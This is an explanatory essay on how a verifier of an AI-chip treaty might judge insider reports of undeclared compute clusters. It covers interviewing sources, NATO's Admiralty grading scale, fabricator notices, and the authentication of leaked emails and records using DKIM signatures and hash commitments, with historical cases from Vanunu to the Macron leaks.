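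Vanunu disappeared a few days before publication. Hounam writes in *Mordechai Vanunu* that some executives wanted to delay or drop the story, and that the paper's senior political columnist thought it was probably a hoax. Neil published anyway. Mossad had lured Vanunu to Rome and kidnapped him, but a hoaxer might equally have run away, so the disappearance was weak evidence either way. The paper could go ahead because it already had the transcripts, the photographs and the experts' opinions.

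### Accurate about the pipes, wrong about the plutonium

Thirty-five years later, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, went back to the transcripts with a computer model of the reactor. They treat Vanunu's information as genuine and consistent, but they reject the newspaper's figure of 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. Vanunu had reported a normal flow of 20.9 litres an hour, containing about 0.175 grams of plutonium per litre. He had also said that the plant closed for four months each year, which leaves 242 working days:

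0.175 × 20.9 × 24 × 242 ≈ 21,200 grams, or about 21 kilograms

The higher figure follows from the plutonium "buttons" he also saw being made. Workers made nine a week, each weighing 130 grams, or about 40 kilograms over the same working year. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin suggest that some of the buttons contained old plutonium that Israel was recycling into new weapons, and that Vanunu could not have known this. Flow rates alone don't show which figure is right, since he also reported some as high as 35 litres an hour. But producing 40 kilograms a year would have needed more uranium and more reactor power than the original design could plausibly support.

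If they are right, an honest eyewitness counted correctly and the total was still off by a factor of two. Vanunu also claimed that Israel was enriching uranium at Dimona with lasers and centrifuges, in areas he was not allowed to enter. That claim remains unconfirmed, although Israel was interested in the technology. A verifier should give each claim its own confidence level, depending on whether the source saw it, inferred it or heard it from someone else.

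### Why a truthful manner counts for little

Hounam immediately thought Vanunu was a careful and honest witness. He was right, but such first impressions are little better than guessing. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. Without special aids or training, people judged 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

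People believe 61% of true statements and 53% of false ones, so finding a source believable multiplies the odds that they are telling the truth by 0.61 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 1.15. A verifier who began at 50% should move to about 53.5%. Experience doesn't help much, since police officers, judges and psychologists do no better than students. People who are confident in their assessments are also no more accurate than those who are hesitant.

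The 54% also depends on the proportion of lies in the experiments, which was usually half. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind. If only one statement in ten were a lie, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time, because they tend to believe people. A judge who believed everybody would score 90% and catch no liars. Nobody knows the proportion of false reports in a treaty channel, so an accuracy figure from these experiments is little use for predicting how well an interviewer would do there.

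Polygraphs can't reliably identify a planted source. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) called the evidence for them "scanty and scientifically weak". Its example made a generous assumption about the test's accuracy and considered 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees, and one that flagged only about 40 people would miss eight of the ten spies. The council did find that tests about a specific incident could perform well above chance when the subjects had no training in how to defeat them. But an intelligence service can give that training to a source it plants, and a genuine engineer who is afraid of prison may appear to be lying.

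Baker and colleagues say better lie-detection technology might help with interviews, but warn that governments could abuse it. Recent results with AI are not encouraging. In 2025 David Markowitz and Timothy Levine published 12 experiments using more than 19,000 simulated AI judges. In one comparison the AI caught about 86% of lies but accepted only about 20% of truths, an average accuracy of 53%. In other settings it tended to judge people truthful. Newer models may do better, but a verifier would need to see them tested on liars prepared by a professional intelligence service.

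### Interviewing the engineer

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011) finds that people miss lies mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly. Asking questions that make the two behave differently therefore helps more than teaching interviewers which signs to watch for.

The verifier should start by letting the engineer describe the whole discovery of the racks without interruption. The cognitive interview, which psychologists developed for eyewitnesses in the 1980s, is built around this kind of open recall. A 2010 review by Amina Memon and colleagues found that, in experiments, the method produced many more correct details and only slightly more errors. Open recall also avoids giving away answers. An interviewer who asks "Was this in the north hall?" has told a fabricator where the verifier thinks the chips might be.

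Interviewers can then ask questions that nobody would rehearse. In a 2009 experiment, Aldert Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs of people about a lunch they said they had eaten together. Some pairs had been to the restaurant and others had made it up. When the interviewers unexpectedly asked each person to draw the place, the liars' sketches matched each other less well, and the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of the pairs from the sketches alone. The engineer has no partner to compare with, but could draw the hall twice, a few weeks apart, and inspectors who know the building could compare both drawings with the real layout.

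The engineer should also give details that somebody could check, such as a delivery date or a contractor's name. Galit Nahari and colleagues have found that liars tend to avoid such details. An anonymous source also has an honest reason to avoid them, since naming a night when only three people were on shift could identify the source. The verifier should explain how it would check a detail before it treats a refusal as suspicious.

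Finally, the verifier should hold back some of what it knows. In a 2006 experiment, Hartwig and colleagues taught police trainees to ask suspects about a mock theft before revealing the evidence. Guilty suspects questioned this way often contradicted the evidence, and the trained interviewers judged about 85% of cases correctly, against 56% for the untrained. When questioning the engineer, the verifier could hold back the hall's floor plan and the deliveries that the host state has declared. This may be harder under Baker and colleagues' proposed scheme, in which the parties could agree beforehand on what a verifier may ask or tell employees. Loyal staff would report the questions to their employer, so the important ones should be on a routine list put to every visitor.

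Most of these experiments involved volunteers with little to lose, and none tested a source coached by a hostile intelligence service. Success rates would probably be lower in treaty cases, but the methods are cheap and still better than trusting a source who makes a good impression.

The verifier should break the engineer's claim into parts, as with Vanunu's. It can check "missing from the register" itself, because it holds the register. "2,000 H100-equivalents" is a calculation, and the verifier should ask who did it. If the chips are H100s in standard eight-chip servers, there should be 250 servers drawing up to about 10 kilowatts each, or 2.5 megawatts in all. An operations engineer ought to know roughly how much power the hall uses and where the extra cooling came from. But any competent engineer could work out consistent numbers without having seen the hall, so the verifier should also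 ask about details that can't be calculated, such as which rack keeps failing or what the installers had to move to make room.

Suppose the engineer walked past 30 servers and heard about the other 220 from a colleague. The verifier then has an eyewitness report of 240 chips and a rumour about the rest. Under the MIRI draft, 240 unregistered chips would still be an undeclared cluster, but they would take about seven weeks to complete a banned training run, compared with six days for all 250 servers. The verifier would next talk to the colleague.

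## Grade the source and the information separately

After questioning the engineer, the verifier needs a short way to tell others how far to trust the report. NATO forces use the Admiralty scale, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. A letter rates the source's reliability and a number rates the information's credibility, and the person grading a report is supposed to judge them independently. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces NATO's definitions from 2003, condensed here:

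| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed: certainly from a different source than the existing information |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, but with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports make it likely, but they may not be independent |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
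| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

F is not a worse grade than E, and 6 is not worse than 5. Both mean that the grader doesn't know.

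### Grading the engineer

The engineer has never reported before, so the source grade is F. The information grade depends on what the verifier counts as earlier information. If the register counts, the report of 2,000 extra chips contradicts it and gets a 5 (improbable). But every report of an undeclared cluster contradicts the host state's declarations, so all of them would get a 5. The verifier should leave the register out of the comparison because it is the accused party's own statement.

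If the verifier's own records showed that its inspectors had walked through the hall last week and seen no such racks, a 5 would be fair. Suppose instead that they have never been in that hall, and that the building's power supply could support another 250 servers. Then no independent evidence confirms or contradicts the report, so the number is 3 and the full grade is F3.

That grade leaves out most of what the verifier has learned. The message was F3 when it arrived from an unknown sender, and it is still F3 after the verifier has confirmed the engineer's job and spent days on interviews. The claim about the 30 servers that the engineer saw gets the same grade as the claim about the 220 that a colleague described, because the colleague is also a new source and the rumour doesn't conflict with anything either.

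### Three-quarters of reports got a B2

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise that J. D. Baker, J. M. McKendry and D. J. Mace had studied in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports were graded. Of the graded reports, 74% were rated B2, and 87% had a letter and number of the same rank on their scales, as in A1, B2 or C3.

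Those figures don't prove that the graders ignored the rule about independence, because good sources supply true reports more often and some matches would arise by chance when B and 2 are both so common. If 80% of reports earned a B and 80% independently earned a 2, 64% would be B2 by chance alone. But a grade shared by three-quarters of reports is little help in deciding which ones to worry about. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, suggested in 2019 that B2 is an "accountability sweet spot" because it lets graders recommend a report without quite vouching for it.

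In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace had officers on an intelligence course grade reports for which the school had set correct answers. The officers' letters differed from the school's about 15% of the time and their numbers nearly half the time. Giving them a step-by-step flow chart made no difference.

When a grader raises the number because the letter is good, readers can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst gives a report a 2 mainly because it comes from a B source. A reader who sees B2 will think the report is supported by both the source's record and its fit with other information, when only the record supports it.

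### What readers take the grades to mean

Samet tested how 37 Army captains finishing an intelligence course read the grades. They did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, two reports each predicted an attack on a different camp, and the captains judged which attack was more likely. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. Over 100 such pairs, the captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

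In another task they saw only the letter and estimated which number went with it. Ten of the 37 treated the two as unrelated, as the Army manual required. The other 27 expected a B to come with a 2 and a C with a 3. At the end, 24 captains said they did not think they could truly judge the source and the information independently.

The captains also estimated the probability that a report with each grade was true. Their averages were 96% for A1, 81% for B2 and 60% for C3. A drop of one number lowered the probability by about 15 points, and a drop of one letter lowered it by about 7. They largely agreed on the order of the grades but not on what each one meant. For a source rated C, with no number, their answers ranged from 40% to 80%, a sixfold difference in odds. Samet left F and 6 out of these tasks because nobody could assign them a probability, so the experiment doesn't cover the grade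 that a treaty verifier would use most.

More recently, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) gave similar tasks to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. When asked how likely a report was to be accurate, participants mostly gave the letter and the number about equal weight, though the analysts thought credible information from an unreliable source (E1) was likelier to be accurate than non-credible information from a reliable one (A5). When asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts favoured A5. The wording of a question can therefore change which half of the grade people rely on. If a verifier asks its staff whether a report is "trustworthy", their answers will depend more on the engineer's reliability than on the credibility of the claim about the chips.

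Kelly and colleagues suggest that the number mattered so much more in 1975 because the captains were judging a concrete event, while participants in their own study saw only grades. The labels had also changed. A 1 used to mean "confirmed by other sources" and now means "completely credible", which is easier to discount when the source is poor.

They also re-examined a 2023 finding by Mandel, Irwin and others that analysts gave less repeatable answers when the letter and number conflicted. The effect largely disappeared under a different formula for measuring error, and Kelly and colleagues consider the question open. Professionals and the public showed much the same patterns, though only 62% of the professionals said they knew the scales. Training may therefore do little to make readers agree, but neither study tested serious training.

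### What hotlines show about first-time sources

Most insiders will probably report to the verifier only once, so F will be the normal grade. The verifier can't look up an insider's record, but it can ask how reports from people in similar positions have turned out. Company hotlines have by far the most data. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports from hotlines run by NAVEX, a compliance firm. In a 2020 article for Harvard Business Review, they said that companies substantiated second-hand reports nearly 50% more often than first-hand ones.

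This is surprising, but it doesn't make hearsay better evidence than first-hand observation. Many first-hand reports are complaints about how a manager treated the reporter, which can come down to one person's word against another's. People who have only heard about a problem may report it only when it is serious and widely known. In the engineer's case, the verifier should record the claim of 220 more servers as a rumour, but should not discard it for that reason.

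NAVEX's yearly figures have tended to show companies substantiating somewhat over a third of anonymous reports and closer to half of named ones. If the rates are 48% for named reports and 36% for anonymous ones, for illustration, the odds of substantiation fall from 0.92 to 0.56, or by about 40%. Part of the gap arises because investigators can't go back to an anonymous reporter with questions, and a report they couldn't substantiate may still be true. An engineer can remove much of this difficulty by giving the verifier a name in confidence or answering messages through a secure channel.

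None of these rates would apply directly to a treaty, because the companies were investigating themselves and had little reason to suspect that a foreign intelligence service was behind a complaint about expenses.

### How far a good record goes

The letter grade can mislead even for a source with a long history. The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) is an exiled opposition group that wants to bring down the Iranian government. In August 2002, it announced in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used satellite images to identify Natanz as a uranium enrichment plant, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw the plant in February 2003. The NCRI also named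 a Tehran workshop, Kalaye Electric, where the IAEA later found traces of enriched uranium.

By the NATO definitions, a source with these successes deserves at least a B. In February 2015, while Iran and six world powers were negotiating over its nuclear programme, the NCRI announced that Iran was enriching uranium at an underground site in Tehran that it called Lavizan-3. Its evidence included a photograph of a heavy door that it said was meant to contain radiation. Open-source researchers traced the picture to the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, examined the site with colleagues and concluded that it most likely belonged to a firm that makes identity documents. The IAEA has never reported an enrichment plant there.

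The group had the same motive in 2002 and 2015, so a verifier could not have distinguished the claims by motive alone. Its access may have differed. The NCRI says its own network in Iran discovered Natanz, but an adviser to Iran's exiled crown prince told The New Yorker in 2006 that a friendly government had given the information to several opposition groups. If the adviser is right, the NCRI earned its B largely by passing on a foreign intelligence service's findings. Being right about a building's location also doesn't show that a source knows what happens underneath it. A verifier should therefore keep separate records for each origin and each kind of claim.

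Also, only reports that somebody has checked should count towards a source's record. Curveball supplied about 100 reports, but nobody confirmed their central claim, so under the NATO definitions the later reports gave no more reason to raise his reliability grade than the first did.

The number has a similar weakness. A 1 requires certainty that the information comes from a different source than what the verifier already has. Two people can meet that test even if both are repeating a third person's claim. This is circular reporting, in which one claim arrives by several routes and looks like it has several sources. Samet describes another case, in which a few sources confirm each other's highly improbable story and it would therefore get the top grade.

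### Proposed repairs

Samet proposed replacing both scores with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything known about the source and the subject. "70% likely" leaves less room for interpretation than "C3". Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, add that numerical estimates can later be scored against what happened. If a verifier gives 70% to ten allegations and seven prove true, its estimates at that level are about right.

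A treaty verifier would struggle to run that test. It might judge only a handful of serious allegations in a decade, and it would learn the truth mostly about those it considered likely enough to inspect, so it would rarely find out whether its 10% estimates were right. A single number also doesn't show where the doubt lies. A verifier might put an allegation at 50% because it can't identify the engineer, in which case it needs another interview, or because the hall seems too small, in which case it needs a floor plan. Samet would have kept a separate record of each source's reliability for managing collection, and a verifier should do the same.

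In *Facts versus Interpretations in Intelligence*, Icard instead proposes replacing the grades with descriptions. A source is honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content is true, indeterminate or false. These categories can describe an honest engineer who misread the register (honest, false) and one who saw the chips but forged the inventory list (dishonest, true). The Admiralty scale has no clear way to record either case. However, a verifier starts a case without knowing whether the sender is honest or the claim is true, so Icard's categories are more useful for recording conclusions than for reaching them.

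American intelligence agencies rely more on prose. Under Intelligence Community Directive 206, first issued in 2007, analysts must cite their sources and describe what affects their quality. A companion directive, 203, lists factors such as access, motivation, expertise, possible bias and possible deception. It also encourages a source summary, a short statement of how strong the evidence is as a whole and which sources the main judgement depends on. For the engineer, a summary might read:

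> An employee with confirmed access to the hall reports seeing about 30 unregistered servers. The employee also says that a colleague described about 220 more, but the verifier has not interviewed the colleague. The employee has not reported before and could gain asylum by reporting. The verifier has not yet tested whether anyone is directing the employee.

That tells a reader far more than F3, but prose can also be vague, as the word "credible" was in the American estimate on Iraq. Detail could expose the engineer, so the verifier would have to give governments a less detailed version than the one in its files.

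A third option is to score access, competence and motive separately. The engineer might get 5 out of 5 for access, because entry logs show they were in the hall, and 5 for competence, because they maintain such servers for a living. If they also stood to gain a great deal from a false report, they might get 1 for motive. Analysts should not average these scores, because the engineer's access and technical skill would raise the average to 3.7 while also making any lies hard to detect. Since most of the captains doubted that they could keep two judgements apart, all three scores may reflect the same first impression.

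The best arrangement is probably a source summary with a separate probability for each claim. Where staffing allows, different people should judge the source and the information, and the person assessing the chips should not see the assessment of the engineer until both assessors have written down their judgements. Nobody seems to have tested this on treaty allegations, but it directly addresses the tendency that the Army studies found. If governments want a letter and a number for their own systems, the verifier can add F3 at the end.

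### Changing a grade and recalling reports

A source's situation changes after the first interview. The engineer might lose the job, receive asylum, run short of money or start working for someone else. The verifier should therefore revalidate a continuing source at fixed intervals, and immediately if the person suddenly gains new access, changes the story or begins to deliver exactly what the verifier hoped for. It should also revisit earlier reports when a later one proves wrong, because a lie in June makes the report from March less credible even if nobody has found an error in it.

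When an agency decides that a source invents information, it can send other agencies a fabricator notice, also known as a burn notice. The notice stops the source from taking the same story to another agency, but only if people there read it and act on it. In 1984 the CIA issued a notice calling Manucher Ghorbanifar, an Iranian arms dealer, a fabricator. White House staff still used him the following year as a go-between in the secret arms sales to Iran that became the Iran-Contra scandal.

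A notice about a person doesn't withdraw that person's earlier reports. The verifier has to recall those reports separately, along with every assessment that relied on them. Scientific retractions give a rough measure of how badly recalls can fail. In 2021, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in which biomedical papers cited already retracted work, and only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction. The researchers who cited that work could have looked up its status, but a diplomat holding a printed summary from last year can't do the same.

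The verifier can prepare for recalls by giving each source a code that stays the same across all their reports, and by listing in each assessment the codes it used. Readers open assessments on a system that shows the current status of every report, so a warning appears beside the old text when a report is recalled. A recall should also state its reason, because fabrication, honest error and lost contact require different responses. If the engineer had forged the inventory list, the verifier would withdraw the list and everything based on it, and reassess the sighting of the 30 servers separately.

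Sharing notices between governments is harder. Each government running its own channel would want to know whether a rejected source had approached the others, but a shared list of names would identify people who had tried to report violations, including some whom the verifier had wrongly rejected. The verifier could keep the list and tell governments only whether a particular person is on it. It would need to log these queries, because a host state could otherwise submit its whole staff directory to find out who was on the list.

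The verifier also needs to rehearse recalling reports. Once a year, it could pick an old report at random and time how long its staff take to find every document that used it. The CIA spent more than a month finding the documents that used Curveball's reports.

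## Authenticate leaked documents and emails

The engineer who reported 2,000 unregistered chips also sent an inventory list, internal emails and a photograph of the racks. To authenticate these files, the verifier has to establish who made them, when, and whether anyone has changed them since. This is a narrower question than whether their contents are true, and the verifier can often answer it without visiting the site.

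### The order of work

Investigative journalists and forensic examiners follow much the same order, starting with the steps that protect the evidence:

1. Secure the original file. The verifier should ask for each email as a file saved from the mail program, not a printout, a screenshot or a forwarded copy. On arrival it computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then locks the original away and works on copies.
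2. Record the provenance, meaning the chain of hands and systems through which the file passed. Who exported it, from which machine, and who has had it since?
3. Examine the metadata (what a program stores about a file, such as its author and last editor) and the format. Anyone can edit metadata, so a clean result proves little.
4. Compare the file with genuine documents from the same office and period. A verifier that receives regular declarations from a laboratory will already know its templates, numbering and job titles.
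5. Check the contents against what other people know, as inspectors did with the forged papers about uranium from Niger. A specialist reader helps. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, an AI-generated 18-page "Uber" paper fooled a technology reporter, but a former ride-sharing engineer knew that companies don't write like that.
6. Ask the alleged author for comment.

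The last step can expose the source. In 2017 reporters at The Intercept showed American officials a copy of a classified report to check that it was genuine. The officials noticed creases in the copy, realised that somebody had printed the report, and found that six people had. One of the six, Reality Winner, had emailed The Intercept from a work computer, and she went to prison. A verifier should leave this step until inspectors are ready to travel. It should then ask the laboratory for a whole class of records, such as every delivery note from that quarter, without revealing which one it has.

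### Photocopies of the Killian memos

In September 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* broadcast a story about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard. It relied partly on memos that Bush's commander, Jerry Killian, had supposedly written in the 1970s. Killian had died in 1984, and CBS had only photocopies. Its source, a retired Guard officer named Bill Burkett, changed his account of where he got the memos and said he had burned the papers he copied from.

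CBS hired four document examiners. James Goodale, a former general counsel of The New York Times, recounts their views in a 2005 article. Marcel Matley and James Pierce thought the signatures were genuine. Emily Will thought they did not match, and Linda James said she could not authenticate the memos without the originals.

Even a genuine signature on a photocopy is weak evidence, because a forger can copy it from another document. The memos that CBS broadcast were photocopies, so examiners could not check the original ink, the paper or the dents that typewriter keys leave. The typeface and layout survived, and within a day bloggers pointed out that they closely matched the default settings of Microsoft Word. CBS had shown the memos to the White House before the broadcast and was reassured when officials did not dispute them, but the officials had no originals to compare them with either.

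In January 2005, CBS released a 224-page report by an outside panel (CBS, 2005). The panel criticised the network for relying on Matley and Pierce but did not declare the memos forgeries. Goodale objected that nobody had come forward to say the broadcast was untrue. Killian's former secretary said that she had not typed the memos but that they reflected what Killian thought. The story may have been true even though the memos could no longer serve as evidence for it.

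A screenshot is the digital version of a photocopy. If the engineer can send only pictures of emails, the verifier should give them about as much weight as the engineer's notes on what the emails said.

### How a mail server signs a message

An email saved as a file can carry much better evidence of its origin. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages with DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which also lets an employee prove a work address. Engineers designed it to stop spammers from faking a sender's domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. But the signature stays in the message, so anyone who obtains the file years later can check it.

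Suppose the laboratory uses the invented domain lab.example:

1. The laboratory creates a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key on its mail server and publishes the public key in the domain name system, the internet's address directory.
2. When an employee sends a message, the server computes a hash of the body, including any attachments.
3. The server selects the header lines it will sign. These must include the sender's address and usually include the recipient, subject and date. It adds the domain, the name of the key and the body hash.
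4. It hashes all of this, signs the result with the secret key and puts the signature in the message's header.
5. Years later, the verifier reads the domain and the key's name from the header and looks up the public key.
6. It hashes the body again and compares the result with the hash in the header. Then it uses the public key to check the signature.

Written as a formula, with *H* for the hash, the signature is

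*s* = Sign(secret key, *H*(headers, domain, key name, *H*(body)))

If both checks in step 6 succeed, a server holding lab.example's secret key signed this message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since. If someone had edited the attached inventory list from 200 chips to 2,000, the body hash would no longer match.

The signature belongs to the domain, so it doesn't prove who wrote the email. It also doesn't prove that quoted text matches the original message. If a manager replies to an earlier email and changes the quoted text, the server will sign the altered version. The date usually comes from the sender's device, although some servers add a timestamp.

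A valid signature is more useful for accusing a laboratory than for clearing it. An outsider would need access to lab.example's mail system to forge a signed email that incriminates the laboratory, and the laboratory has little reason to forge one itself. But the laboratory holds the secret key, so it can write an email today, date it last year, and sign it to support its defence.

### When the signature fails

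The most likely problem with the engineer's emails is a missing signature. Many organisations sign only mail that leaves their own system, so an email between colleagues may never get one. Forwarding is another common cause, because it creates a new message and usually drops the original header.

Organisations also replace their keys from time to time and remove the old public key from the directory. A verifier then cannot check the signature on an older email unless somebody saved the key. The verifier could avoid this with little effort by recording every declared laboratory's public keys each day.

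The problem is worse if the secret key becomes public, because anyone can then produce valid signatures. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, urged Google in 2020 to publish its old secret keys routinely, so that thieves could no longer prove stolen mail was genuine. If laboratories did this, the verifier could still rely on a message it had received and hashed before the key was published.

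An intruder with an employee's password can send a new message from the real account, and the server will sign it like any other. An intruder who steals the server's secret key can also forge backdated messages. A rival state planning a false accusation might well manage either.

If the verifier blacks out the recipient's name to protect the engineer before showing an email to the other parties, they can no longer check the signature, because the redaction changes a signed line. The verifier would have to show them the full email, ask them to trust its own check, or use a zero-knowledge proof.

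### The Hunter Biden laptop emails

In 2019 Hunter Biden, the son of Joe Biden, apparently left a laptop at a repair shop in Delaware. The shop's owner gave the materials to the FBI and a copy to Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's lawyer, who passed it to the New York Post. Joe Biden called the laptop a "Russian plant" in a 2020 presidential debate.

The Washington Post later obtained a copy on a portable drive from a conservative political researcher. It asked Green and another security expert, Jake Williams, to examine the drive independently. The Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) reports that they used cryptographic signatures to verify nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 emails. They could not verify the rest or reach firm conclusions about most of the drive's contents.

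They found no clear evidence of tampering, but careless handling had damaged some files that might have revealed it. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022), the newspaper reported that other people had also written to the drive, both before and after the first news stories and long after the FBI had taken the laptop. Careless handling can destroy evidence that the whole drive is intact, but it doesn't weaken a valid DKIM signature on a surviving message.

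The Washington Post also looked for confirmation outside the drive. Swedish government records matched emails about an office that Hunter Biden rented, and bank documents from Senate investigators matched others. Reporters also checked some messages with their recipients.

The unverified emails may still have been genuine. Snopes' *Latest in the Hunter Biden Laptop Saga* (2022) covers a later examination for CBS News, whose expert judged the laptop real. At Hunter Biden's trial in 2024, an FBI agent testified that the laptop's serial number matched Apple's records for his account. It was wrong to dismiss everything on the laptop as a Russian fake, but also wrong to treat 22,000 emails with valid signatures as proof that the other 107,000 were authentic.

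### False items among real ones

A forger can exploit that second mistake. On 5 May 2017, two days before the final round of France's presidential election, hackers released files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. They had broken into the accounts of at least five of his colleagues. *The Macron Leaks Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019) reports that the stolen material contained nothing incriminating, so the hackers altered some of it. One fake message included the reminder "don't forget to buy c. for the boss", a hint at cocaine.

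Just before a legal ban on electioneering began at midnight, Macron's campaign said that the leak mixed fakes with authentic documents, according to Lawfare's *The Macron Leaks*. Macron's head of digital operations then boasted that the campaign had made some of the fakes itself to confuse the intruders, according to CSIS's *The Macron Leaks*. A laboratory that expects leaks could plant false documents too. If an honest engineer passed one on, the laboratory could discredit the whole report by exposing the fake.

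WikiLeaks later published 71,848 emails from Macron's campaign and marked 21,075 of them, about 29%, as verified, according to Fortune (2017). VOA's *Wikileaks Publishes 20,000 Leaked Emails from Macron’s Campaign* explains that WikiLeaks verified emails with DKIM and posted the rest "for context". The verified emails can't be used to estimate how many of the others are genuine, because they aren't a random sample. A forger without the secret key has to put false messages among the unsigned ones, so any fakes would be concentrated there.

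Forgers can also hide a lie inside a real document. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab could study one such case closely because they had the originals. In October 2016, hackers tricked David Satter, an American journalist critical of the Kremlin, into entering his password on a fake Google page. About two weeks later, a pro-Russian group called CyberBerkut posted documents from his account. One was a report about an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

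Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) compares the two versions. Satter's report listed 14 articles, but CyberBerkut's version had 24. Someone had removed references to Radio Liberty, changed dates to fit, and added articles about corruption around Vladimir Putin, including some by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The edits made it look as if Americans were paying for all of them. Nearly all the added articles were real, so a reader who looked them up would have found the altered report more convincing. CyberBerkut also posted the report as screenshots, which carried no metadata from the original file.

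The same group altered files stolen from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation. In a budget, someone added a row for Navalny's anti-corruption foundation and put a dollar amount in the column for approval dates. In a strategy paper, someone changed "news site" to "news sites" but left the "an" in front. The originals proved that the files had been altered. A careful reader might have caught these errors without them, but a more skilled forger would have avoided such mistakes.

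A verifier should therefore authenticate each of the engineer's files separately, and mark any file it can't check as unverified, no matter how many of the others are genuine. Within each file, it should concentrate on the lines the accusation depends on. The accused laboratory is the obvious source of an original for comparison, but it may refuse to provide one or may provide an altered version.

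### A real spreadsheet with a false origin

On 29 November 2026 an anonymous account on X posted a spreadsheet that it described as a list of influencers paid by the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the US Democratic Party's governing body. The account credited "an extremely trustworthy source within the organization". Lead Stories' *NO Evidence Post Shows List Of Influencers Paid By DNC* (2026) found no evidence linking the sheet to the party. The sheet has no column for payments and appears to be a talent agency's roster, listing 157 names with demographic details and audience figures.

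Another account had posted the same images in March 2025, with almost the same wording. Many of the names on the list also appear among the clients of an agency called Palette. Election records show that the DNC paid Palette's media company $210,000 in 2022 and nothing since. Nothing connects that payment to the people on the list, though somebody who wanted to believe the post could take it as confirmation.

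Comparing this spreadsheet with the agency's own copy would not have exposed the deception, because only the accompanying description was false. A similar deception about chips would use a genuine inventory of 2,000 processors from a declared site in another city, which the sender says came from this hall. The verifier should search for earlier appearances of the file and compare the list with every declared site. It should also check what connects the chips to the hall. If only the engineer's covering note does, the list doesn't support the claim that the chips are there.

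### Records from an AI laboratory

Emails and spreadsheets are relatively easy to fake. Other laboratory records are harder for an outsider to invent, mainly because somebody else holds a matching record. The table ranks them from hardest to easiest to forge without inside access. The order is a judgement, as nobody seems to have tested these records against skilled forgers.

| Record | What an outsider would need to forge it | What it leaves open |
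|---|---|---|
| A file matching a hash that the laboratory had already sent to the verifier | A way to break the hash function or get into the laboratory's systems beforehand | Whether the laboratory's own file was truthful |
| Chip serial numbers | Real numbers that fit the manufacturer's sales records | Where the chips are now |
| Purchase orders | Matching entries at the supplier, the shipper and the bank | Whether the goods arrived at this site |
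| Code repository history | A long, consistent series of changes | Whether the code ever ran |
| Job-scheduler logs | Knowledge of the format and plausible figures | Whether the jobs ran as recorded |

The verifier must collect the hashes in advance. Suppose the agreement obliges each laboratory to send the verifier a hash of every new inventory, purchase order and log on the day the file is created. The laboratory adds a long random number to each file before hashing it, so nobody can work out the contents by testing guesses. If the engineer later supplies a file with its random number, the verifier computes the hash and looks for it in its records. A match proves that the laboratory had committed to exactly that file on the day it sent the hash. If a rival state had stolen a real inventory and changed a few lines, as someone did with Satter's report, the altered version would not match.

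However, a laboratory hiding 2,000 chips would probably keep its records out of this system, so a genuine inventory of the hidden cluster would have no matching hash, just like a forgery. A missing hash is therefore only weak evidence of forgery, even though a match is strong evidence of authenticity.

Serial numbers are the most useful thing the engineer could bring from the 30 servers they saw. The verifier can, without alerting the laboratory, ask the manufacturer who bought those chips. It can also check the register to see whether another site has declared them. But a rival state could copy real numbers from chips it owns. H100s allow a further check because each contains its own secret key and can sign a random number that the verifier has just chosen. A valid reply shows that the sender can reach a real chip now, but not which building it is in. Running the test might also leave a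 trace that identifies the engineer.

Purchase orders are easy to forge, so the verifier should look for the same order in the supplier's books, the customs declaration and the bank transfer. Records from a supplier abroad are better evidence than records from one the host state controls.

In Git, the most common system for tracking changes to code, each change has an identifier that depends on its contents and on the identifier of the change before it. Altering an old change therefore alters every later identifier. This reveals tampering only if somebody outside the laboratory recorded an identifier earlier. Otherwise a forger can build a whole new history with any names and dates, and AI coding tools have made that much easier.

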